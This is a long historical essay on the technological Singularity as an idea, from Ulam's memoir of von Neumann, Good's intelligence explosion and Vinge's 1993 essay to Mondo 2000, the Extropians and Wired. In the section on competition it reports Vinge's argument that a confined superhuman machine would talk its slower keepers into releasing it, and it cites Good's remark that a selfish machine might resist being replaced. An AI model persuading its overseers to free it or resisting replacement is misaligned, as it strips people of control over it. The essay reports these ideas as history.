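# The Technological Singularity as a Cultural Idea in the 1990s and 2000s

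## What "the Singularity" meant, from von Neumann's remark to Vinge's 1993 essay

The technological Singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, usually driven by greater-than-human intelligence, breaks with all earlier history. In the most common version, people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, the machine designs a better one, and soon the course of events no longer depends on human beings. The word comes from mathematics and physics, and writers capitalise it when they mean this idea. The American mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge gave the idea its present name in the early 1980s. Over the next two decades it spread from science fiction to Californian magazines, mailing lists and lectures, and then to bestselling books and conferences.

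The texts that later enthusiasts quoted as their founding documents only partly support the common description of that period. In that description, enthusiasts treated the Singularity as an event bound to arrive, which people could await and perhaps welcome but would not have to build or steer. This inevitability claim is the belief that the Singularity will come whatever any particular person or group does. Anyone who thinks the Singularity is contingent can't just watch the trend lines and get ready, but has to ask who should build the machine that would bring it about, how, and whether anyone should.

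### A sentence in an obituary

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on early computers and the hydrogen bomb, died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote a long memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam (1958) recalled, in a single sentence, a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

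That is thin evidence that von Neumann had a theory of the Singularity. Ulam put the sentence just before it in quotation marks, as von Neumann's own words, but not this one. He gave no date for the conversation and did not say which of them supplied the word "singularity". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, introduced the passage as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann, which attributed rather more to von Neumann than Ulam had. Ulam also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, in letters they exchanged that winter (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958), that his draft was "written in haste" and still uncorrected. The draft already contained the sentence, and Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word.

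The phrase "essential singularity" has a precise meaning in mathematics, which both men would have known. A function has a singularity at a point where it stops being well behaved. At a pole, such as 1/z at z = 0, the values tend to infinity. At an essential singularity, such as e^(1/z) at z = 0, the values have no limit, finite or infinite, and however close one goes to the point, the function comes near every possible value. On the next page of the memoir, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", the procedure of extending a function beyond the region where one first knew it. Continuation cannot pass through a singularity, so the metaphor, taken strictly, describes a point where extrapolation fails rather than something becoming infinite. Ulam may have meant something less exact, since "essential" is also an ordinary English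 word.

Von Neumann published his own view of accelerating technology in the *Fortune* article *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), and it does not involve superhuman machines. He observed that faster technology had mostly not shortened the time that large undertakings took. Human reaction times and habits fix most time scales, so people used the greater speed to cover more territory in the same time. The industrial world had relieved its tensions for two centuries by expanding geographically, and it was now running out of room. He expected this crisis to deepen between 1955 and 1980 and wrote that nobody could say how it would end.

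Von Neumann, the first name in later histories of the Singularity, thought that no one could stop technological progress but that its outcome was undecided. In a passage of the article collected on the quotation site organism.earth, he argued that technologies and the sciences beneath them are so intertwined that suppressing one would eventually mean suppressing them all. The remaining option, according to another passage reproduced in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, was a long sequence of "small, correct decisions". Ulam recalled that after 1945 von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, and that he was wrong.

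### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of a machine that designs a better machine came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. It offered a mechanism for what Turing had described in 1951, when he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) placed Turing's passage early in a timeline of such ideas.

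Good's best-known statement of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

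The argument rests largely on the definition, but it also needs some further assumptions, which Good had partly considered three years earlier. One is that machines can reach the required level. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with devices merely "fantastically useful" for looking things up, but he thought there was probably no ceiling. Another is that the machine will want to build its successor. Good saw that a selfish machine might prefer not to replace itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, such as by growing larger. He said little about a further assumption, that design is the bottleneck, so that the better machine does not have to wait years for experiments and factories. He used "explosive" in a fairly modest sense, to mean progress far faster than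 in any science up to then.

The 1962 essay also described how machine intelligence might be achieved and when. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching a baby's intelligence from there would be mostly a matter of expense, and a baby Newton's would cost a small percentage more. Engineers could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he was more cautious, saying that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century, but neither forecast came true.

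Good saw building the first ultraintelligent machine as an urgent project. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine, and most of the rest discusses how to build one, using a theory of how groups of brain cells carry meaning. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Once it existed, he thought, an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow.

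Good also thought that the machine's aims mattered. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion could lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". His 1965 sentence about the last invention ends with a similar condition, that the machine be "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. People who quoted the sentence later often left this condition out. The collection of Good's sayings on organism.earth puts a full stop after "need ever make", so his conditional hope reads as an unconditional prediction.

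### Vinge's page in Omni

Vinge (1944–2024), a novelist, taught mathematics at San Diego State University until he retired in 2000 to write full-time, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Vinge, Vernor*. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, where it occurred to him that once human-equivalent machines existed, the creative impetus would no longer come from people. He then published a piece of about 900 words on the idea in the January 1983 issue of Omni, a popular science magazine. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a page on his website, calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

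On the Omni page, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition that he compared to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", because nobody could see into it and events would pass beyond human understanding. He thought writers like him could no longer write realistic stories about an interstellar future, because they could not honestly extrapolate that far. To set a story more than a century ahead, he argued, an author needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

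The metaphor slightly confuses two features of a black hole. Physicists use "singularity" for the centre, where the equations of general relativity give infinite values and stop predicting anything. The event horizon, the surface from within which no light returns, hides the interior from an outside observer. Vinge complained that as a writer he could not see past a certain point, so the horizon is the better comparison.

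### Three meanings under one word

By 1983 the word covered three claims, and later writers switched freely among them. Accelerating change is the claim that the pace of technological progress keeps rising along a regular curve, an idea the inventor Ray Kurzweil later became famous for charting. The intelligence explosion is Good's runaway series of machines designing better machines. The prediction horizon is the claim that nobody can say anything useful about life after greater-than-human intelligence exists.

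None of the three ideas (accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a horizon beyond which the future is unknowable) implies the others. Ulam's sentence describes accelerating change and a horizon but no superhuman mind. Good's explosion could follow a century of slow progress if somebody then found the right design. The horizon could exist without an explosion, since a single mind much cleverer than ours might make the future unpredictable even if it improved slowly. In the 2001 interview, Vinge said that von Neumann thought advanced progress made the future unknowable, whereas Vinge himself thought the fundamental reason was that technology creates something smarter than human. He had written in 1993 that without superhuman intelligence there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

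Others were less careful than Vinge to separate his meaning from accelerating change. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", printed in the magazine Analog in 1989 and also quoted in the Historical Dictionary, a speaker credits Vinge with the idea but explains it as a time when change comes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us.

Mixing these claims matters because evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A smooth curve of computer speeds supports accelerating change in computer speeds, but it gives little reason to believe that a machine can redesign itself and no reason to think that the results must be incomprehensible. The three claims also differ in whether they encourage people to wait for the Singularity or work toward it. Accelerating change gives people a reason to wait, because the curve doesn't show anyone's decisions. An intelligence explosion requires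 someone to build the machine that starts it. The horizon discourages plans for what comes afterwards but has no bearing on what people do beforehand.

### Exponential growth and growth to infinity

The word suggests something mathematical, a quantity that shoots up to infinity on a definite date. The growth that most people had in mind does nothing of the kind. Let W stand for some measure of technological capability. If W grows in proportion to itself, then

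dW/dt = kW, which gives W = W0·e^(kt),

where W0 is the starting value and k the growth rate. This is exponential growth, the pattern of compound interest. It gets large but is finite at every date. It also has no special moment on it: a stretch of the curve from any century looks the same as a stretch from any other once one rescales the axis, so the "knee" where the line seems to turn upwards depends on how somebody drew the graph.

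A true singularity needs growth that feeds on itself more strongly. Suppose that the percentage rate of growth is itself proportional to W, so that a world with twice the technology improves twice as fast in percentage terms. Then

dW/dt = kW².

Dividing by W² and integrating gives 1/W0 − 1/W = kt, and so

W = W0/(1 − kW0t).

The denominator reaches zero when t = 1/(kW0). With kW0 = 0.02 a year, that is after 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into the half-century. Here are the two laws side by side, both starting at 1 and both growing at first by 2% a year:

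| Years elapsed | Exponential, dW/dt = kW | Faster, dW/dt = kW² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 45 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | no finite value |
| 100 | 7.39 | no meaning |

Any power of W above 1, not just the square, produces an infinity at a finite date, while a power of 1 or less never does. The two curves are also hard to tell apart for a long time. After 25 years they differ by about a fifth, which is well within the uncertainty of any attempt to measure "technology" as a single number.

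Good's argument is consistent with either law. If each machine designs a successor twice as capable in half the time its own design took, the intervals shrink like the doublings above and the series ends at a finite date. If improvements get harder to find in proportion to the designer's intelligence, the intervals stay equal and growth is exponential. If the difficulty rises faster than that, the explosion slows down. Good gave no reason to prefer one case. Vinge wrote in 1993 of more intelligent entities arriving "on a still-shorter time scale", which is the first case, and a few lines later of "an exponential runaway", which is the second.

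Nothing in the world will reach infinity, even where an equation does. Machines need energy, materials and time to run, and some limit of this kind will constrain growth before the fiftieth year. The infinity is a sign that the equation has stopped describing its subject. On that reading, the word "singularity" fits only one of its three meanings well, the prediction horizon.

### The 1993 essay

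Vinge gave his full statement of the idea in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The essay was subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". In its abstract, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He then asked whether this could be avoided and, if not, whether people could guide events so as to survive.

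Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

He was more confident because there were several routes, so if one failed, the others would remain. But the four routes are not independent. He wrote that the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware, and in comments he added in 2003, printed in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he said that the biological route depends on it indirectly too.

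In his 1993 essay, Vinge predicted from decades of steady hardware improvement that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had complained to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, so Vinge gave a more specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought the range reasonable.

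Vinge's window depends heavily on a guess about the brain's computing power, and experts disagreed about that power at a workshop he described, held in August 1992 at the computer maker Thinking Machines. Some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain's raw power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would reach parity in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people supposed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a common reading of Moore's law, closing a thousandfold gap takes about 15 years, until 2007, near the start of Vinge's window. Closing a ten-billionfold gap takes about 50 years, until 2042, well past the window's end. Vinge thought that if the gap was that large, hardware progress might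 stall before anyone closed it, in which case there might never be a Singularity.

Vinge did not think the Singularity was certain. He took seriously the arguments of philosophers and physicists that machines cannot think, and he described what would happen if the Singularity never came. Hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines that never woke up. In 2003 he added what he by then considered the best argument against his view, that engineers might have the hardware and still be unable to organise the software. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If that were true, exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in usefulness, and there would be no runaway.

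The prediction horizon in the essay is also less absolute than its reputation suggests. Vinge spent pages on what might lie beyond the Singularity, although he wrote that people would have to discard their models and later told the technology magazine Wired, in an interview that Elon University dates to January 1995, that things beyond that point are "completely unknowable". He separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind, and observed that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would not add up to a human insight. He considered human extinction possible, but he also imagined futures in which human-equivalent minds served as components in larger ones, or in which minds could copy and merge parts of themselves.

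### Whether competition makes it inevitable

Vinge argued that if the technological Singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he reasoned, so a country that forbids an advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Progress would therefore continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

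Vinge used the same reasoning against proposals for controlling superhuman machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining them and examining their output safely. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would get a year of thought for every 32 seconds outside, and Vinge argued that over some years of thinking the prisoner would surely find advice that led the masters to open the door. He thought building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour versions without them.

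Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone stopped. The argument is serious, but it assumes that the parties cannot hold one another to an agreement. Whether they can depends on how many laboratories are able to do the work, what it costs, and how easily an inspector could detect it, and Vinge discussed none of these. If only a handful of very expensive and visible projects could succeed, the fear he imagined every government feeling might be enough to produce an agreement.

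The essay's argument from competition also has an internal difficulty. It assumes that whoever builds a superhuman machine first gains something, but Vinge insisted elsewhere that such a machine would be no more anyone's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed him would see no advantage in winning. Vinge could fairly have replied that competitors might benefit from each advance without knowing which would be the last, since he expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who took it. That would make the pressure to compete very strong, but the Singularity's arrival would still depend on the competitors' ignorance, which people can reduce. The argument also leaves the date open and is consistent with a delay of thirty years.

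The argument therefore supports the conclusion that there would be strong pressure to build such machines, if they are possible. Vinge himself called the Singularity's coming "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible, but he was much less fatalistic about how it would come. He wrote that "we are the initiators". He added that even the largest avalanche starts from something small, and that people are free to set the initial conditions and make things happen in less harmful ways, although the right nudge may not be clear.

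Vinge made the nudge concrete with a long list of research projects in what he called intelligence amplification, the use of computers to improve human thinking. They included chess tournaments open to teams of a person and a machine, tools that would combine a mathematician's intuition with a computer's speed, and software to make groups work better than their members. He thought this was an easier route than artificial intelligence alone, and that the worldwide Internet was the fastest-moving part of it. He had hoped it would also prove clearly safer, but he concluded that it did not, because amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and a machine built from nothing could turn out kinder than a mind with millions of years of deadly competition behind it. He was sure only that the projects deserved consideration and might give people more options.

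In 2003, Vinge wrote that whether foresight can help steer the change may depend on how fast it happens. In a "hard takeoff", the transition takes a few hundred hours and would be very hard to plan for. The worst case would be two nations racing each other to get there first. A "soft takeoff" takes decades or more than a century, which leaves time to experiment and correct mistakes. Anyone who treats the Singularity as purely a matter of waiting assumes something about that speed, usually without saying so.

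### The readers: Whole Earth and the dot-com boom

A slightly changed version of the essay appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of Whole Earth Review, a magazine that came out of the counterculture, the American movements descended from the 1960s that sought to change society through consciousness, drugs, communal life and, for one wing, technology. Fred Turner's history *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) follows the technological wing. Turner distinguishes the New Left, which organised and protested, from what he calls the New Communalists, who moved to communes and hoped to change society by changing minds. Stewart Brand started the Whole Earth Catalog for them in 1968, a large-format guide to books, tools and equipment with the motto "access to tools". In Turner's account, Brand and his circle later transferred their hopes from the commune to the personal computer and the network.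 People from this background were used to thinking of technology as something an individual picks up and uses, which suited Vinge's pages on intelligence amplification better than his paragraph on competition.

The commercial internet boom known as the dot-com era ran from roughly 1995 to the crash of 2000 and 2001. It began in earnest when Netscape, which made a popular web browser, went public in August 1995. Investors then bid up shares in almost any company with a website until March 2000, when the Nasdaq index of mainly technology shares peaked. By October 2002 the index had lost more than three quarters of its value. Vinge wrote his essay in 1993, before the boom, and the network he admired was largely made up of university machines and Usenet discussion groups. When readers found the essay a few years later, processor speeds, network traffic and share prices were all rising.

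## Californian magazines and the Extropians, 1984 to 1996

By the time Whole Earth Review printed Vinge's essay, the editors of other Californian magazines had been telling readers for almost ten years that technology would soon change what a human being is, though they usually had other names for the change. The most popular of these magazines began as a newspaper about psychedelic drugs and was published from a house in the Berkeley hills.

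### From High Frontiers to Mondo 2000

Ken Goffman moved from upstate New York to Berkeley in 1982. In an interview for Vice's *Mutant Yuppies, LSD, and Cyberpunks*, he said he had come to cause "the total transmutation of everything", an ambition that came from an LSD trip on the night John Lennon was shot. Writing as R. U. Sirius, he published the first issue of High Frontiers in 1984. It featured Timothy Leary, the former Harvard psychologist who had become America's best-known advocate of LSD, and Terence McKenna, a lecturer on psychedelic plants. McKenna also paid for part of the issue, according to the media scholar Shira Chess in *Mondo 2000*. Chess is writing a book about the magazines with Sirius, and she describes the people she interviewed for it as "deeply unreliable narrators".

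On the Mondo 2000 website, Sirius recalls printing about 2,000 copies of each of the magazine's first two issues, but Stevenson (2013), in *The web as exception*, puts the initial run at 1,500. By 1988 the magazine was selling 18,000 copies, which Sirius, in *The Invention of Reality Hackers*, calls solid for a zine (a home-made magazine).

That year he renamed it Reality Hackers. He had been reading cyberpunk, a new kind of science fiction about hackers, computer networks and brain implants, and he thought it described what his magazine should cover. He also wanted technology companies to buy advertising because, as he later wrote in an essay quoted by Boing Boing, "acid dealers didn't advertise." His ten-point description of the reality hackers listed things that people do rather than events that they expect. The points included using high technology for "a life beyond limits", making big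 bureaucracy impossible, and blurring the distinction between technology and magic.

The new name was a commercial mistake. In "Cyber Pioneers", a 1996 *Seattle Times* profile, Sirius recalled that distributors thought *Reality Hackers* was a cult magazine about cutting people up. After two issues, he and his co-publisher Alison Bailey Kennedy, who wrote as Queen Mu, relaunched the magazine in 1989 as *Mondo 2000*. Kennedy owned the house where they produced it and, according to Chess, paid for almost the whole operation.

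In their first editorial, Sirius and Kennedy announced a magazine about what to do until the millennium came. They promised "radical assaults on the limits of biology, gravity and time" and an end to artificial scarcity, and told readers that the kids were already at the controls. Readers could take this as a call either to wait for the millennium or to help bring it about. The editorial was also partly a joke. Sirius admitted to The Seattle Times that the staff made up some of the technical material and "oversold the cyberpunk thing like crazy", because they wanted hippies, punks and bohemians to become technical.

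The magazine continued to cover drugs regularly, with pieces on tarantula venom, older psychedelics, and "smart drugs", which supposedly improve memory and concentration. The people who made it took part in what they covered. In Document Journal's *Inside ‘Mondo 2000,’ the cyberpunk magazine* (2021), Sirius described an afternoon when the Grateful Dead lyricist John Perry Barlow arrived asking for the hallucinogen DMT. Everybody present smoked some, including a San Francisco Examiner reporter who had just interviewed Sirius and went on to write a glowing article.

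Contributors wrote most hopefully about virtual reality, although they weren't always sure what it was for. An article in the first issue on a project at the software company Autodesk predicted that people would visit virtual worlds much as they visited health clubs, museums and pick-up bars. The writer Howard Rheingold went further, claiming that sex at a distance, through suits that sense and transmit touch, was "inevitable given the rate of progress in the enabling technologies". This is a small example of the inevitability claim, and it overlooks demand. Engineers may be able to predict when they could build such a suit from the rate at which sensors and processors improve, but that rate is little evidence of whether anyone will pay to develop one or want to wear it.

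Barlow gave a different argument for inevitability in a joint interview with Mitch Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus and later quit. The interviewers asked Kapor whether he could have turned the company towards his own values. Barlow answered for him that large businesses run themselves, and that expecting a founder to direct one was like assuming that a coral polyp can run a reef. In Vinge's argument from competition, too, the system produces an outcome that none of its members chose. But Barlow and Kapor had recently founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which gave legal help to young hackers facing prosecution, so they evidently thought that a few people could still change the course of events in courts and legislatures.

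### Leary's programme and Vinge's word

Many of the ideas in Mondo 2000 came from a programme Leary put forward in the 1970s. After his release in 1976 from a prison sentence on drug charges, he began to campaign for SMI²LE (space migration, intelligence increase and life extension). In *Neuropolitics* (1977), he presented these goals as the "tactics of evolution". Eloff's *Leary, Mondo2000, and TESCREAL*, a later essay on the magazine's website, summarises the book's forecast that by 2000 people would be immortal, travelling through space, and raising their intelligence with computers and drugs.

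Leary took the idea of colonies in orbit from Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who had worked out engineering designs and costs for them. Leary did no such technical work himself. In *California Dreamin’*, the historian Patrick McCray follows the groups that formed around O'Neill and notes that O'Neill was careful to keep his distance from Leary. McCray calls people like O'Neill "visioneers" because they combined a vision of a transformed society with detailed technical studies.

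Leary's plan to raise human intelligence by chemistry or computers corresponds to two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman minds. But his programme included no machine that could design a better one, and so no intelligence explosion. It had no prediction horizon either, since he readily described life in the orbital colonies. SMI²LE was also an agenda that people would have to carry out, even if he thought evolution favoured it.

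It is harder to say how much Mondo 2000's readers heard of the Singularity itself. The first issue included an interview with Vinge in a feature on cyberpunk writers, so the editors knew his work. Eloff, writing decades later, when the word had become common, remembers the magazine's bestselling 1992 anthology, *A User's Guide to the New Edge*, as full of "paeans to the coming techno-singularity". Stevenson reproduces the anthology's list of about fifty topics, from aphrodisiacs to zines. The list has three entries on drugs and others on brain implants, longevity, nanotechnology, robots and artificial life, but none on the Singularity or artificial intelligence.

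The omission is fairly good evidence of the editors' priorities because of how they made the list. Sirius explained that they first drew themes from past issues, then asked whether they had covered everything that obsessed their "hip friends" and wrote new paragraphs for whatever was missing. Thinking machines were apparently not among those obsessions. Contributors who did write about minds and machines usually expected the two to merge. Gareth Branwyn, who edited the magazine's street technology pages, wrote "We're becoming cyborgs" and added that shrinking devices would soon merge with their owners. In that future, the reader becomes superhuman and nobody is left behind, which is a much more comfortable prospect than Vinge's.

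Douglas Rushkoff's book *Cyberia* (1994) brought the same scene to general readers. Rushkoff spent time with hackers, ravers and users of psychedelics around San Francisco, and reported that they thought of reality as something people could design. Some of them saw the growing computer network as the wiring of a global brain, with human beings as its neurons, and looked forward to taking part in its awakening. Vinge had similarly suggested that a large network and its users might "wake up", but he listed this among the ways the human era could end.

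### The Extropians

The Extropians were a much smaller group than the readers of *Mondo 2000*, and they did use Vinge's word. Their founder grew up in England as Max O'Connor. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s and, according to *The Observer* (1995), became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American company that freezes people after death. He then moved to Los Angeles to write a doctorate on personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person over time. There he met Tom Bell, and the two started a magazine called *Extropy* and took new names, Max More and Tom Morrow. They printed fifty copies of the first issue in autumn 1988, according to *The Subculture*, a chapter of the online history *The Genesis Book*.

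The title was meant as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. More's definition grew over the years, and *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defines extropy as "a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth". These qualities have no common unit, so nobody can calculate extropy as a physicist can calculate entropy, and the word served as a name for everything the group wanted more of.

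More set out the group's shared attitudes in a series of numbered versions, like software. Christian Transhumanism Wiki's *Extropianism* preserves version 2.5, whose five principles have initials that spell "BEST DO IT SO":

- Boundless expansion is the search for more intelligence, more personal power and an unlimited lifespan.
- Self-transformation is continual improvement of one's own mind and body.
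- Dynamic optimism is a positive expectation that leads to action.
- Intelligent technology is the use of science to overcome natural limits.
- Spontaneous order is a preference for arrangements that arise from voluntary dealings between people rather than from central direction.

In the third principle, More distinguished his optimism from both blind faith and pessimism. He argued that people who trust an outside power to deliver progress become passive, and he wanted an optimism that would make them do the work. An Extropian who expected the Singularity to arrive without any effort would therefore have been breaking the movement's rules.

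Cryonics is the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them. It goes back to 1967, when a California group froze a retired psychology professor named James Bedford. Its advocates couldn't say how revival might work until the mid-1980s, when the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular machines that could repair frozen tissue cell by cell. McCray found that cryonics societies were among the first groups to embrace the idea. Members have to arrange payment and paperwork well in advance, but after that they can only wait for strangers to invent the repair machines. Cryonics could also work without a Singularity, because a frozen person loses nothing if the technology takes two centuries instead of thirty years, provided that the company survives and keeps the tanks cold.

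Extropy's contributors came largely from the networks that McCray describes. Keith Henson, who co-founded a society to promote O'Neill's space colonies, wrote an article on how to "sell" cryonics. Fred Chamberlain, a founder of Alcor, also wrote for the magazine, and Drexler took part in one of its printed debates. Reboil's *Extropy*, which indexes issues 2 to 17, also lists a long series on neural networks, an article by Hal Finney on electronic cash and one by the roboticist Hans Moravec called "Pigs in Cyberspace". According to Deku-shrub's *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives* (2017), the magazine's first subtitle was "Vaccine for Future Shock", which More later changed to "Journal of Transhumanist Thought".

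The Extropians differed from psychedelic mystics mainly in their rationalism. More called his outlook "rational transhumanism" and told The Observer that there might be no supernatural force in the universe. A life-extension advocate quoted by McCray used the slogan "immortality is mathematical, not mystical." The Extropians did not object to drugs as such, and More wrote about psychedelics and mind expansion in the third issue of Extropy. But they treated a drug as a tool that might or might not work, whereas McKenna and others treated it as a source of knowledge about where history was going. The difference was clear when Leary died in 1996. He had arranged for a cryonics company to freeze him, but changed his mind shortly before he died and was cremated. More's article in the final issue of Extropy was called "The Heat Death of Timothy Leary".

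Some Extropians looked for ways to check their forecasts. In an article in issue 8, the economist Robin Hanson proposed "idea futures", markets in which people bet on disputed questions of science and technology. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a computer passes some agreed test by 2010 and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, the price implies a chance of about 30 per cent. Anyone certain that the computer will pass would expect to more than triple their money by buying and holding, so enthusiasts who declined to buy would reveal that they were less sure than they sounded.

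Hanson also ignored the prediction horizon. In "If Uploads Come First", printed in issue 13, he supposed that engineers learn to copy a human brain into a computer before they can build an artificial mind from scratch. He reasoned that copies would be cheap to make, so they would multiply and compete for work, and wages would fall even while total wealth rose. He laid out his steps, so readers can dispute each one. He assumed that supply and demand would still operate among minds running on computers. Someone who took Vinge's "opaque wall" literally would not accept that assumption.

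The movement's politics were strongly libertarian. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) named the novelist Ayn Rand and the economist Friedrich Hayek as influences, and early issues of Extropy carried articles called "Privately Produced Law" and "Our Enemy, 'The State'". Hayek had argued that a market coordinates knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no planner could collect. The Extropians extended this argument to technology as a whole, which implied that nobody needed to steer progress and that an authority that tried would probably do harm.

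This politics complicates their rejection of waiting, because Extropians thought each individual should work hard for the future, but most of them distrusted the institutions through which a society might decide together what to build. Vinge thought governments could not stop the competition, and most Extropians would have opposed any attempt to do so. They did see that some technologies were dangerous. In issue 12 Hanson, Finney, Drexler and others debated "nanarchy", a scheme for automated police and defence systems that would guard against the misuse of molecular machines. The debate suggests that the Extropians, though they favoured spontaneous order, could imagine cases where it would not be enough.

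The Extropians were using Vinge's word by August 1991, nineteen months before he presented his essay to NASA. *Lexicon of Terms*, which draws on the group's list of coined words, has an entry from that month by the Extropian Mark Plus, who coined "Singularitarian" for someone who believes that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history. Still, the singularity did not dominate the magazine. Of the roughly 170 titles that Reboil lists, two contain the word: an article on wormholes in issue 11, whose title includes "A Post-Singularity Phase Change", and an interview in issue 13. Life extension and nanotechnology appear far more often, though titles are only a rough guide to contents.

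The group also wrote a list of frequently asked questions for newcomers, part of which survives as *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*. Two of the questions were "What is the Singularity?" and "When will the Singularity occur?", the second of which presupposes that it will occur.

The Extropy Institute, which More founded in the early 1990s, organised five conferences, the first explicitly transhumanist ones according to *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More* (Goertzel, 2010). *The Subculture* reports that the community grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. Members had their own handshake, linking fingers and shooting their hands upwards until their arms were straight, and some came to events dressed as space colonists. *The Subculture* also lists R. U. Sirius among the members who followed More in changing their names, but Goffman was already editing High Frontiers under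 that name before Extropy existed.

### Whole Earth Review and Wired

Stewart Brand, the founder of the Whole Earth Catalog, was responsible for the reprint of Vinge's essay. He wrote in an introduction that the idea of the Singularity had haunted him since he came across it in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). Brand was guest-editing the Summer 1993 issue of Whole Earth Review and invited Vinge to contribute. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject, and the magazine ran a revised version that winter, across eight pages. Four years earlier, it had printed an essay by McKenna in a special section on plants as teachers.

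Brand told readers he was persuaded that accelerating technology was already distorting institutions and expectations, "whether or not we are approaching a metaphorical 'event horizon'". He slightly changed the emphasis by putting accelerating change first and treating the superhuman mind, which Vinge considered essential, as only a possibility. Readers who doubted that machines could think therefore still had a reason to take the essay seriously.

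The essay also carried a notice that let anyone copy it for non-commercial purposes, as long as they copied all of it. This suited the internet of the time, where people passed texts from server to server, and meant that readers who found the essay online usually got Vinge's doubts and qualifications along with his predictions.

Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe had launched Wired in San Francisco earlier in 1993. According to the Seattle Times profile, Mondo 2000 grew out of parties, drugs and the publisher's money, while Wired started with a business plan. Wired paid writers about twenty times as much as Mondo 2000 did and hired several of them away, including Sirius. In 1994 it ran a profile, "Meet the Extropians", which gave More's few hundred followers a national audience.

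*Wired* published its interview with Vinge, *Singular Visionary*, in 1995. Kevin Kelly, the magazine's executive editor, approached him first of all as the writer of *True Names*, a 1981 story about people who meet behind false identities in a shared virtual world. When Kelly asked what the mathematical idea would mean as a "cultural singularity", Vinge declined the broader term. He said that apocalyptic visions of all sorts were about, but that his own was "very narrow": if people ever make machines as smart as humans, machines smarter than any human will follow soon afterwards.

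Vinge still said "if" about the Singularity in the interview, which had a large audience. He said that a trip fifty years ahead would show him either the Singularity or the detailed reasons why it cannot happen. That is a longer period than the essay's, which ended in 2030. He was gloomier about control, and thought technology was close enough to being out of control that human intervention had become "a weaker and weaker constraint". His wording leaves open that intervention could still change the outcome.

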